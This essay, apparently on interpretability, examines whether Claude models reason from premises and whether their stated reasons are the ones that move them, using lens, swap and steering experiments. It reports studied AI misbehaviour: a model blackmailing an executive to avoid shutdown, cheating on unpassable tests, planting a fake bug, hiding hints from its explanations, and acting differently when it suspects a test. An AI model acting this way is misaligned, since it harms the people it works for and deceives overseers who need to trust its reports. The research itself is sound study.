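To continue "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and recall how many legs it has. Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed to "6".

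They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap that only damaged the model's processing would seldom produce the one answer that fits the new concept, so these rates are good evidence that the models were using the intermediate step. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have had another route to the answer or the lens vector may have poorly matched the model's own representation of the concept.

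Other examples involve plans and calculations. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping that representation for "light" made the line end with "morning light", which also changed the word before the rhyme. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 at a later layer, and 49 only near the end. Both 21 and 42 are the result of one step and the starting point for the next, much as the conclusion of one argument can be a premise in another.

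#### Rival explanations of the swaps

The "spider" vector might already contain a little of "8", in which case replacing it with "ant" would also add some "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If the added "6" explained the result, both swaps should start to work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) describes how a model could complete the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without ever working out that the country is France. It could have one direction for Frenchness and another for capital cities, and add them together to reach "Paris". Nanda thinks this unlikely, because in some layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate step ("France") works much better than swapping the answer ("Paris"). If both were mostly Frenchness,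 the two swaps should work about equally well.

The replication gives this alternative more support. Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several results, including those on multilingual prompts. But on two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors have a simple relation. The team's versions of the rhyming and arithmetic tests also failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still accepts that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory, but the replication was weakest on multi-step reasoning, where a state would most obviously work as a premise.

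### Inside and outside the J-space

The two-step results don't show whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations, since a direction that the lens misses might represent "spider" just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which typically explained 10–15% of the variance, and a much larger part outside it. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions, with the following results.

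| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the J-space's coordinates for the original concept at their normal values while swapping the outside part. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the outside part works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

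Both partial swaps produce an activation whose two parts conflict. If "China" replaces "France" only inside the J-space, most of the activation still fits France. The percentages show that in such conflicts the J-space, though smaller, usually determines the answer. They don't measure how much each part normally contributes, because such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. A probe trained on the whole activation could easily rely on the larger part, which carries most of the variance but influences the answer much less.

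### One concept in sixteen kinds of question

A premise should be useful for more than one question. The researchers tested this with prompts that required different facts about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They made the same swap in the J-space for every prompt, replacing "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

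The full test used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four functions and four items, which makes twelve ordered pairs of items for each function and 192 trials overall. The swap made the appropriate answer the model's first choice in 76 trials, or 40%. A double-strength swap, which removes and adds twice as much of the two vectors, succeeded in 101, or 53%. Doubling the strength does more than exchange two amounts, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how often an ordinary exchange works. Both totals count each question separately, so they don't show how often one replacement worked for all four functions, as a fully general premise would require.

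Swaps worked best for countries, whose lens vectors were strongly present before the intervention, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were weakest. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representations of them may not align with the vectors for words like "three".

The weights also provide some evidence. The researchers measured how strongly each MLP layer amplifies different directions, on a scale where a random direction scores 1. In the middle layers, lens vectors reached about 10, while the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy lens vectors from one position to another with unusual accuracy. One would expect a model to treat contents this way if many later computations needed them.

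Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, urge some caution about this in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. The lens selects vectors for their effects on the output, so we should expect those vectors to have large effects inside the model too, even if each produces them in a different way. The test with sixteen functions is less open to this objection, because a swap succeeds only if the answer fits both the new concept and the question.

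### The Spanish passage

The next experiment keeps the content the same and changes the task. The model read a short Spanish passage that never names its language, then received one of four kinds of task: name the language, use that knowledge to answer another question, continue the passage, or determine whether the passage switches language partway through. For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence. For all four, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question.

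| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches | Yes | Yes |

The lens found the language's name at similar rates in all four kinds of task. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or use it to answer another question. The swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect a switch.

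A passage being in Spanish is a good reason to continue it in Spanish. "Spanish" could be read from the model's activations while it did so, but changing that representation made no difference. Likewise, the woman who hoovered to annoy her neighbour had a good reason to hoover that she did not act on. The detection task is stronger evidence that the model did not use "Spanish" as a premise. If it had inferred a switch from "the passage is in Spanish" and "this sentence is in French", replacing "Spanish" with "French" should have made it answer "no". It did not, so the model evidently noticed the French sentence in some other way, perhaps by comparing the words directly.

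The model may still use information about the language when it continues the passage, because the swap changed two directions at the positions of the question and left the passage's own words alone. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the study, reasonably concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the one that leads to report and flexible reasoning. A probe could not have separated the two routes. An intervention on a single task could not have done so either, because a researcher would have judged the state unused after testing only continuation, or the basis of the answer after asking only for an author.

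### Counting characters in a line

"Spanish" was present in the J-space even when the model didn't need it there. Other information enters only when a task calls for it. Fixed-width text breaks each line at roughly the same column, so a model that continues it has to track line length. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such passages with three different instructions, and swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

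When the model continued one of these passages, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens output, and the swap didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions and it answered "46", which the swap changed to "65". When it was asked which letter the number starts with, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write one. It answered "F", for "forty", and the swap changed this to "S", for "sixty". The results followed the same pattern across eleven passages.

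The last question is especially relevant to premises because the model had to take a number it doesn't normally put into words and use it for an unusual purpose. When it only continued the text, it must have used information about line length that the lens didn't find.

### Suppressing the J-space

The researchers also suppressed much of the J-space at once. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens vectors across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking the output directly. Removing vectors across the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The model's predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

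In tests on fourteen tasks, suppression hardly affected multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, or questions whose answers the model could copy from a passage. It severely affected translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, and trivia questions. On these, Sonnet 4.5 with suppression did considerably worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The results also nearly fit a simpler division, between choosing or copying an answer and composing one. Lens vectors are defined as directions that promote words, so removing them could interfere with writing even when little reasoning is involved. But on school mathematics problems, suppression impaired the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, which counts against this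 explanation because writing out the steps means producing far more text. Once the intermediate results are written out, the model apparently relies less on holding them internally.

The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. The Spanish passages and the line lengths are better evidence for the division, because in both cases different tasks used the same information and only some of those tasks depended on the J-space.

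### Words, concepts and propositions

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". For longer words, the researchers averaged the activations from passages written so that the word would come next, and corrected for the activations' typical spread. Swapping the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But researchers must choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, this method sometimes produces the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

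A word in the lens's readout also does not always stand for a separate content. After the model had read "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, the readout included nearly all of them after the model had read only the first few. With unrelated words, it included only about six of those already read at any point. The related words in the readout seem to reflect a single topic, so it would be a mistake to credit the model with a premise about whales.

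Chalmers raises a more basic problem about lists of active concepts. A premise is a proposition, so "the animal is a spider" can support a conclusion, but "spider" alone can't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. The swaps are some indirect evidence of structure, since the model probably wouldn't have answered "6" unless it had treated "ant" as the animal in the question. But that structure must lie either outside the J-space or in some arrangement of its contents that the lens can't detect.

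The lens also has practical limits. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and show others by mistake. A reader of Nanda's review tested a public lens on a small Qwen model to see if it could detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that uses only the words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. However, the lens gave no false positives on control cases. More tests should follow, since researchers can now download lenses for eight models from Hugging Face's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

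### Availability and support

Many later computations can evidently use some of Claude's internal states, as many arguments can use one premise. It is less clear that those states support the results as a premise supports a conclusion. Suppose a model has to name the thing that usually goes with salt. Swapping "salt" for "bread" would presumably change its answer from "pepper" to "butter". This would count as a success by the study's standards, but the answer would change only because the words go together. The idea of salt needn't support any conclusion about pepper. Gottlieb and colleagues, who think language models only associate, could say the same of "spider" and "8". They could add that the model associates "France" with several things, and that the question determines which one it produces.

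Butlin and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that reasoning requires later thoughts to follow from earlier ones according to rules of inference, and they count the spider swap and the arithmetic as evidence that earlier states of the J-space shape later ones. The arithmetic is the better example because getting from 21 to 42 depends on combining 21 with the instruction to multiply by two. Even so, the step could accord with a rule without the model following that rule.

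An experiment inspired by Dehaene and colleagues comes closer to testing how a content bears on an answer. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For instance, a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. The model was then told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the model's answers when it was told to name the country, but it said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different one.

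By construction, the "France" vector tends to make the model say "France". But when the instruction made the implied country the wrong answer, the vector in the earlier layers helped the model avoid saying "France". A simple association between a concept and its name would not produce this reversal, though an association that depends on context might.

A direct test would keep the concept and change which answer it supports, as the news about the broken thermometer does. The published swaps don't test this, because they only change which concept the model has. Researchers could add to the question about the web-spinning animal that it has lost a leg. A model that uses "spider" as a premise should then answer 7, and after a swap to "ant" it should answer 5. If the prompt then says that the animal didn't lose a leg after all, the answers should return to 8 and 6.

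Premises also have to work together. Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a set of widely available representations but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single stream in which they interact. Some may be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little interaction between the two groups. Each group could then serve many computations of its own kind, but the model might be unable to combine representations from both in a new argument. The attention heads that copy J-space contents might connect the representations into a single stream. However, the published scores are averages, so these heads may carry only fragments of the J-space.

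Nobody has yet explained how a concept enters the J-space. If "spider" gets there because the model has worked out which animal spins webs, the first step of the spider question, like the second, may be an inference. If it gets there only because "webs" and "spider" often occur together in text, the model could use it correctly without having had any reason to accept it. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities because it replaces the concept after the model has arrived at it.

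## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that move it

Someone can give true reasons for an action and leave out the one that moved them. A woman who hoovers at seven to annoy her neighbour could truthfully tell a visitor that the house needs it and that she will be busy later, and the visitor could only guess whether she had left something out. Language models also justify their answers readily, and often well. Researchers who can read and alter a model's activations are better placed than the visitor, because they can compare the model's explanation of an answer with the computation that produced the answer.

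### Adding without carrying

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made several such comparisons for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output. To draw these graphs, they trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million units. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran the substitute on each prompt using the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms where its activations differed from the original's. Each graph shows the stronger influences between units on the way to the output.

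Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the model. The researchers tested it by suppressing groups of units in the model itself and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and warn that even those graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

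The explanation is sound as a justification, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95. It is also partly accurate, because the model did use the last digits, but the researchers found no carrying in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned a different method for doing them through a separate process. If so, training need not have connected the model's explanations to the method it uses.

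### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In a harder calculation, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, but according to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the units for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps led to the new one instead.

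The model's written working uses 0.8 to support the answer 4, but the model had derived 0.8 from 4. For comparison, the researchers gave it a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. The model then worked out that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

If the user was good at trigonometry, their answer might have been a good reason for saying 4. A model that wrote "I am relying on your answer" would have given its motivating reason, and the reader could have judged that reason. The graph can't show why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often wouldn't have.

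In another case, the stated reason and the internal evidence agree. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain that word, but units for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct disorders it had also been representing.

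### Planted hints

An attribution graph covers one output at a time, so to measure how often models disclose what influenced their answers, researchers give them a known reason for an answer and check whether their explanations mention it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints, some correct and some wrong, to questions for two models that write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. On the harder of two sets of questions, the rates were lower than on the easier set by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1, in relative terms.

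*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and leaked information about the grading. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The models acknowledged appeals to consistency least often, at 35.5%. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

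These rates depend heavily on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We therefore can't safely conclude that newer models are more candid than Claude 3.7 Sonnet just because most of their scores are higher.

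A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases a model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking, and that the reverse almost never happened. Young takes the gap to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. A milder explanation is that short answers leave out most of the thinking, including the hint. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

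Young also cites a study of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that the model can justify a helpful hint's answer without citing the hint, but has to address a harmful hint because it conflicts with the model's own working.

#### What the hints leave open

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objects that using such hints takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. The results may therefore be weak evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a story about how the model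 reasoned.

This is good advice for anyone monitoring a model that is carrying out a complicated plan, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a model rejected their loan application. A long and careful explanation may leave out exactly those considerations that take no effort to use, such as a juror's dislike of an accent.

The experiments also change the prompt rather than the model's internal states, so they show that a hint affected the answer but not how. A model told that a professor favours option A might take this as evidence for A, or the hint might simply make it more likely to write "A".

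### Arguing for an option the model had rejected

Models will also justify choices they didn't make. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 choices with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the opening of its reply to commit it to the option it had rejected, then let it continue. It argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual error or gave a third person an implausible preference, it defended the opening only 3% of the time.

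The researchers had picked the option, so those arguments can't be why the reply favoured it. People also sometimes defend choices they never made. But the model's activations did contain a sign of the conflict. Just after the words that committed the model to the unwanted option, the Jacobian lens, which reads out words a model is disposed to say, showed "BUT". The word was much weaker in the control conditions and in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. A researcher using the lens would have had some warning, unavailable from the text alone, that the argument didn't reflect the model's own preference.

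### Injected thoughts

A model could hardly report its reasons reliably without access to its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this access by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model about its state. The researcher therefore knows the right answer, which is rarely true when a model describes itself. Models sometimes noticed the added concept and named it correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that open models detected added concepts at a moderate rate and never claimed to detect one when none had been added.

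Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test to the J-space. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, began its reply with a claim to have found one, and let it name the thought. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning. It named the injected concept in most trials across 100 concepts. The injection didn't make the model write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the vector was not simply making it write the word at every opportunity.

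As in the swap experiments, the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space had the most effect. This part, which here typically made up 6–7% of the representation's variance, led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the lens vector did. The part outside the J-space rarely did, even at several times the strength.

Since the reply already included a claim to have found a thought, this version tests whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it detects one unprompted. A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, a model answered that no concept had been injected, although its middle layers carried clear signals of one, which weakened towards the output. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

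*Introspection or entropy?* discusses a stricter requirement, that a model having a thought about love, for example, must represent that it is having that thought and not only represent love. Its author accepts that, in limited cases, some models report injected concepts accurately and that these reports depend on the injected state. But to name "lightning", a model may need only an active state for lightning and a question that calls for a word.

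Even a model that passed the stricter test would have reported only that a concept was present. To give a reason, it would also have to report what the concept did. Researchers could test this by injecting the concept "rent" while a model sets a credit limit, confirming that the limit changes, and then asking the model to explain the limit. If it mentioned only income, it would have failed to report a known influence.

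### Removing a reason the model gives

An experiment on blackmail comes closer to testing whether a model's stated reasons move it. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In its reasoning, the model called the situation a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

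Removing one set of states changed the model's stated reason and occasionally its behaviour. The model's belief that it was being tested was evidently one of the things restraining it, but seldom the only one. Without that belief, the model usually still refused and said that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. To find out whether this ethical reason also restrained the model, the researchers would have had to remove it as well.

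### Training a model to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to create a link between what a model would say and what it does. They reasoned that if models think using representations of things they might say, changing what a model would say in a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

Researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of ten thousand tasks and asked it a question that invited reflection, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. The prompt included principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, to help the model write its reflections. The researchers then trained the model to produce the reflections without the principles in the prompt. They trained it only on the reflections, not on its actions in the tasks.

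The researchers tested the model on two sets of cases that never asked it to reflect. In the first, an agent has failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and the model must report on its progress. In the second, the model plays a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant who must exaggerate risks to increase fees. Another language model scored the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

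| Test | Model | Score | Score with the vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fake bug | Trained to reflect | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | Trained to reflect | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fake bug, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement, and the gap between the trained and original models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. The result for hidden instructions is much weaker. The trained model lost a little over half of its gain, but the original model also became more deceptive without the vectors, so the gap fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in that case must come from something else, perhaps from concepts missing from the researchers' word list or from changes that the lens can't detect.

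In the first test, concepts like those the model had learned to cite when asked to reflect also made it more honest when it wasn't asked to reflect. Training created this agreement between the model's stated principles and its behaviour, so it is not evidence that models ordinarily act on the principles they state. It is also unclear whether "honest" gave the model a reason to admit the fake bug or just made honest-sounding text more likely. Replacing "honest" with "loyal" might help distinguish these explanations. If the model was acting on the concept, it should start to protect whoever it considered itself loyal to, and not merely become less honest.

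### Desperation

Some states change what a model does without being plausible justifications for it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, then removed directions that also varied a lot in neutral text.

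They used the resulting vectors to steer the model in another version of the blackmail scenario. The final Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test so often that it did not attempt blackmail, so they used an earlier snapshot. Without steering, the snapshot attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In separate programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time under strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time under equally strong steering towards it.

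One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. In one example with the "desperate" vector added, the model noticed that most of the test lists rise in equal steps, and it applied a formula for such lists after checking no more than ten entries. The text shows no sign of desperation. The model said it used the formula for its speed, which is sensible and probably true. But speed doesn't explain why the model cheated when it could have reported that the time limit was unreasonable, as it did in an example without steering. The added vector is part of that explanation, and the model didn't mention it.

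When the researchers steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often and offered moral arguments for doing so. In one run it wrote that preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value. The researchers knew they had turned down a state that usually goes with hesitation, but a reader of that run would think the argument moved the model. The argument may still have played a part, since nervousness can affect how much weight someone gives a consideration without being a consideration itself.

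#### Whether the vectors represent emotions

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors track situations that people describe in emotional language. The "desperate" vector, for example, might represent an agent running out of options. This affects whether the state could be a reason. Being desperate does not count in favour of blackmail, but people do offer "I had no other choice" as a justification for extreme measures, even if it's a poor one here. Steering with the vector would have the same effect whichever interpretation is correct.

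Peiris points out that the steered programmer's calm tone is odd if desperation was driving its behavior. The tone is only weak evidence against desperation, because people can be desperate and composed. Peiris also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector rose while that model was trying to prove something unprovable and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris takes these changes to follow the model's situation, though a person who believed the proof would feel satisfied too. Peiris also suggests a better test, which is to measure the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported other internal signs of concealment in those episodes but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat, something other than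 emotion would have to explain the concealment.

The evidence from reading the vectors is weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test on stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Averaging a fixed vector for each word in a story identified the right emotion from twelve options 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Vocabulary alone therefore carries much of the information, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model represents emotions in any deeper sense. This doesn't weaken the steering results, because they concern the vectors' effects on the model.

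### When the stated reason matches

Suppose the lender who uses the credit network sends every applicant the same letter, which says that their limit depends on their income. The letter is true, but the lender would still send it if an engineer rewired the network's output to depend on rent instead. A stated reason can therefore match the operative one without being caused by it. The match shows that the explanation is accurate in that case, but to trust the next explanation, we would need evidence that the operative reason produces the explanation.

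The preeclampsia case is open to the same doubt. The model's explanation can be found in any textbook, so the model might have given it regardless of what led it to ask about the patient's vision. When the researchers suppressed the units for preeclampsia, the question changed. They would also need to check whether the explanation changed accordingly. The blackmail experiment did measure both what the model did and what it said about the situation, but removing the words for "fake" and "test" might have stopped the model from calling the situation a test simply by making those words harder to produce.

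A true explanation may also cover only a small part of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to seek high scores from the flawed programs that score models during training, one of which supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". That answer came mostly from a general tendency to suggest chocolate whenever food came up, and only a little from the units that represented the scoring programs' biases. Suppressing those units still changed the answer to "vegetables". If the model had said it was trying to score well, it would have named a cause that was needed for the answer but left out most of what produced it.

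A stated reason can also be accurate without being good. If a model's explanation correctly reports that it chose A because a professor suggested it, we still have to ask whether the professor knows the subject. The explanation of 36 + 59 has the opposite fault, because carrying the 1 is a good reason to answer 95 but is not how the model got there.

Davidson's climber shows why a model may not have acted for the reason it states, even when intervention confirms that the stated reason caused the behavior. If the climber cited his belief that loosening his grip would free him, removing that belief would change both his explanation and his grip, but the belief was still not his reason for letting go.

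To rule out this kind of accident, researchers could use a defeater, like the news about the broken thermometer. If a model explains that it chose A because a professor did, they could add that the professor was answering a different question. A model that had treated the professor's opinion as evidence should return to its own answer and stop citing the professor. If it still chooses A and gives a new argument for it, the professor's opinion probably influenced it in some other way.

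## Where the comparison with human minds holds and where it fails

People are the clearest example of creatures that act for reasons, so a test that they would routinely fail can't be the right one for language models. If a friend says they took a professor's advice, we usually believe them. We don't test the claim by telling them that the professor was answering a different question and watching what they do. But experiments on brains, and on people's explanations of their own choices, give some idea of which tests people would pass.

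### Reading information from the brain

Neuroscientists use classifiers much as interpretability researchers use probes. For example, they record a person's brain activity while the person looks at stripes tilted one way or the other, and train a classifier to predict the tilt from the activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They object that even a linear classifier is "greedy", meaning that it will exploit any difference in activity between the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference.

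A classifier's accuracy may reveal little about which signal it uses. Neuroscientists agree that the primary visual cortex, V1, represents orientation, and classifiers can use brain scans of V1 to decode the orientation of stripes a person is viewing. But the scans are too coarse to pick out the columns of cells that respond to each orientation. Neuroscientists don't know whether the classifier is exploiting uneven sampling of those columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image.

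Decoding accuracy can also lead researchers to the wrong region. In one study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT (also called V5), an area that specialises in motion, even though most MT cells encode direction and fewer than half of V1 cells do. Failure to decode a feature doesn't show that a region lacks it, either. In macaques, researchers could not tell from scans of some face-selective regions whose face the animal was looking at, although recordings from single cells showed that those regions strongly represent identity.

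Comparing the decoder's performance with the person's helps somewhat. When people judged shapes in a scanner, researchers could decode the type of shape from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, but decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly only in the later area. That suggests the person's judgement drew on the later area, but Ritchie and colleagues warn that information in a region can correlate with behaviour even if the brain doesn't act on it.

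Part of this problem disappears in a neural network, where researchers can read every activation exactly instead of averaging over large groups of cells. Even with exact measurements, however, a classifier still uses any information that helps it predict, including information the network itself doesn't use.

### Stimulating and silencing the brain

Interventions on MT come closer to showing that its activity serves as evidence. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and received a drink if it was right.

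Neighbouring MT neurons usually prefer the same direction of motion. The researchers placed an electrode among neurons with a shared preference and passed a weak current through it on a randomly chosen half of the trials. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30, the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often.

General disruption is an unlikely explanation for these results. The current had little or no effect when the electrode was in a part of MT that covers a different region of the visual field from the dots. In one experiment, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, whose neurons preferred opposite directions, pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Harding requires this kind of expected change of a representation. The current apparently made the neurons misrepresent the dots, and the monkey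 judged accordingly.

Newsome and colleagues also measured the current's effect as an equivalent change in the evidence. In one experiment, the current changed the monkey's choices as much as having an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another, as much as an extra 20.1%. Interpretability researchers could similarly work out how much extra evidence in a prompt would have the same effect as a steering vector. If no amount of relevant evidence reproduced the effect, the vector would probably be doing something other than representing evidence.

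#### An area that tracks the decision

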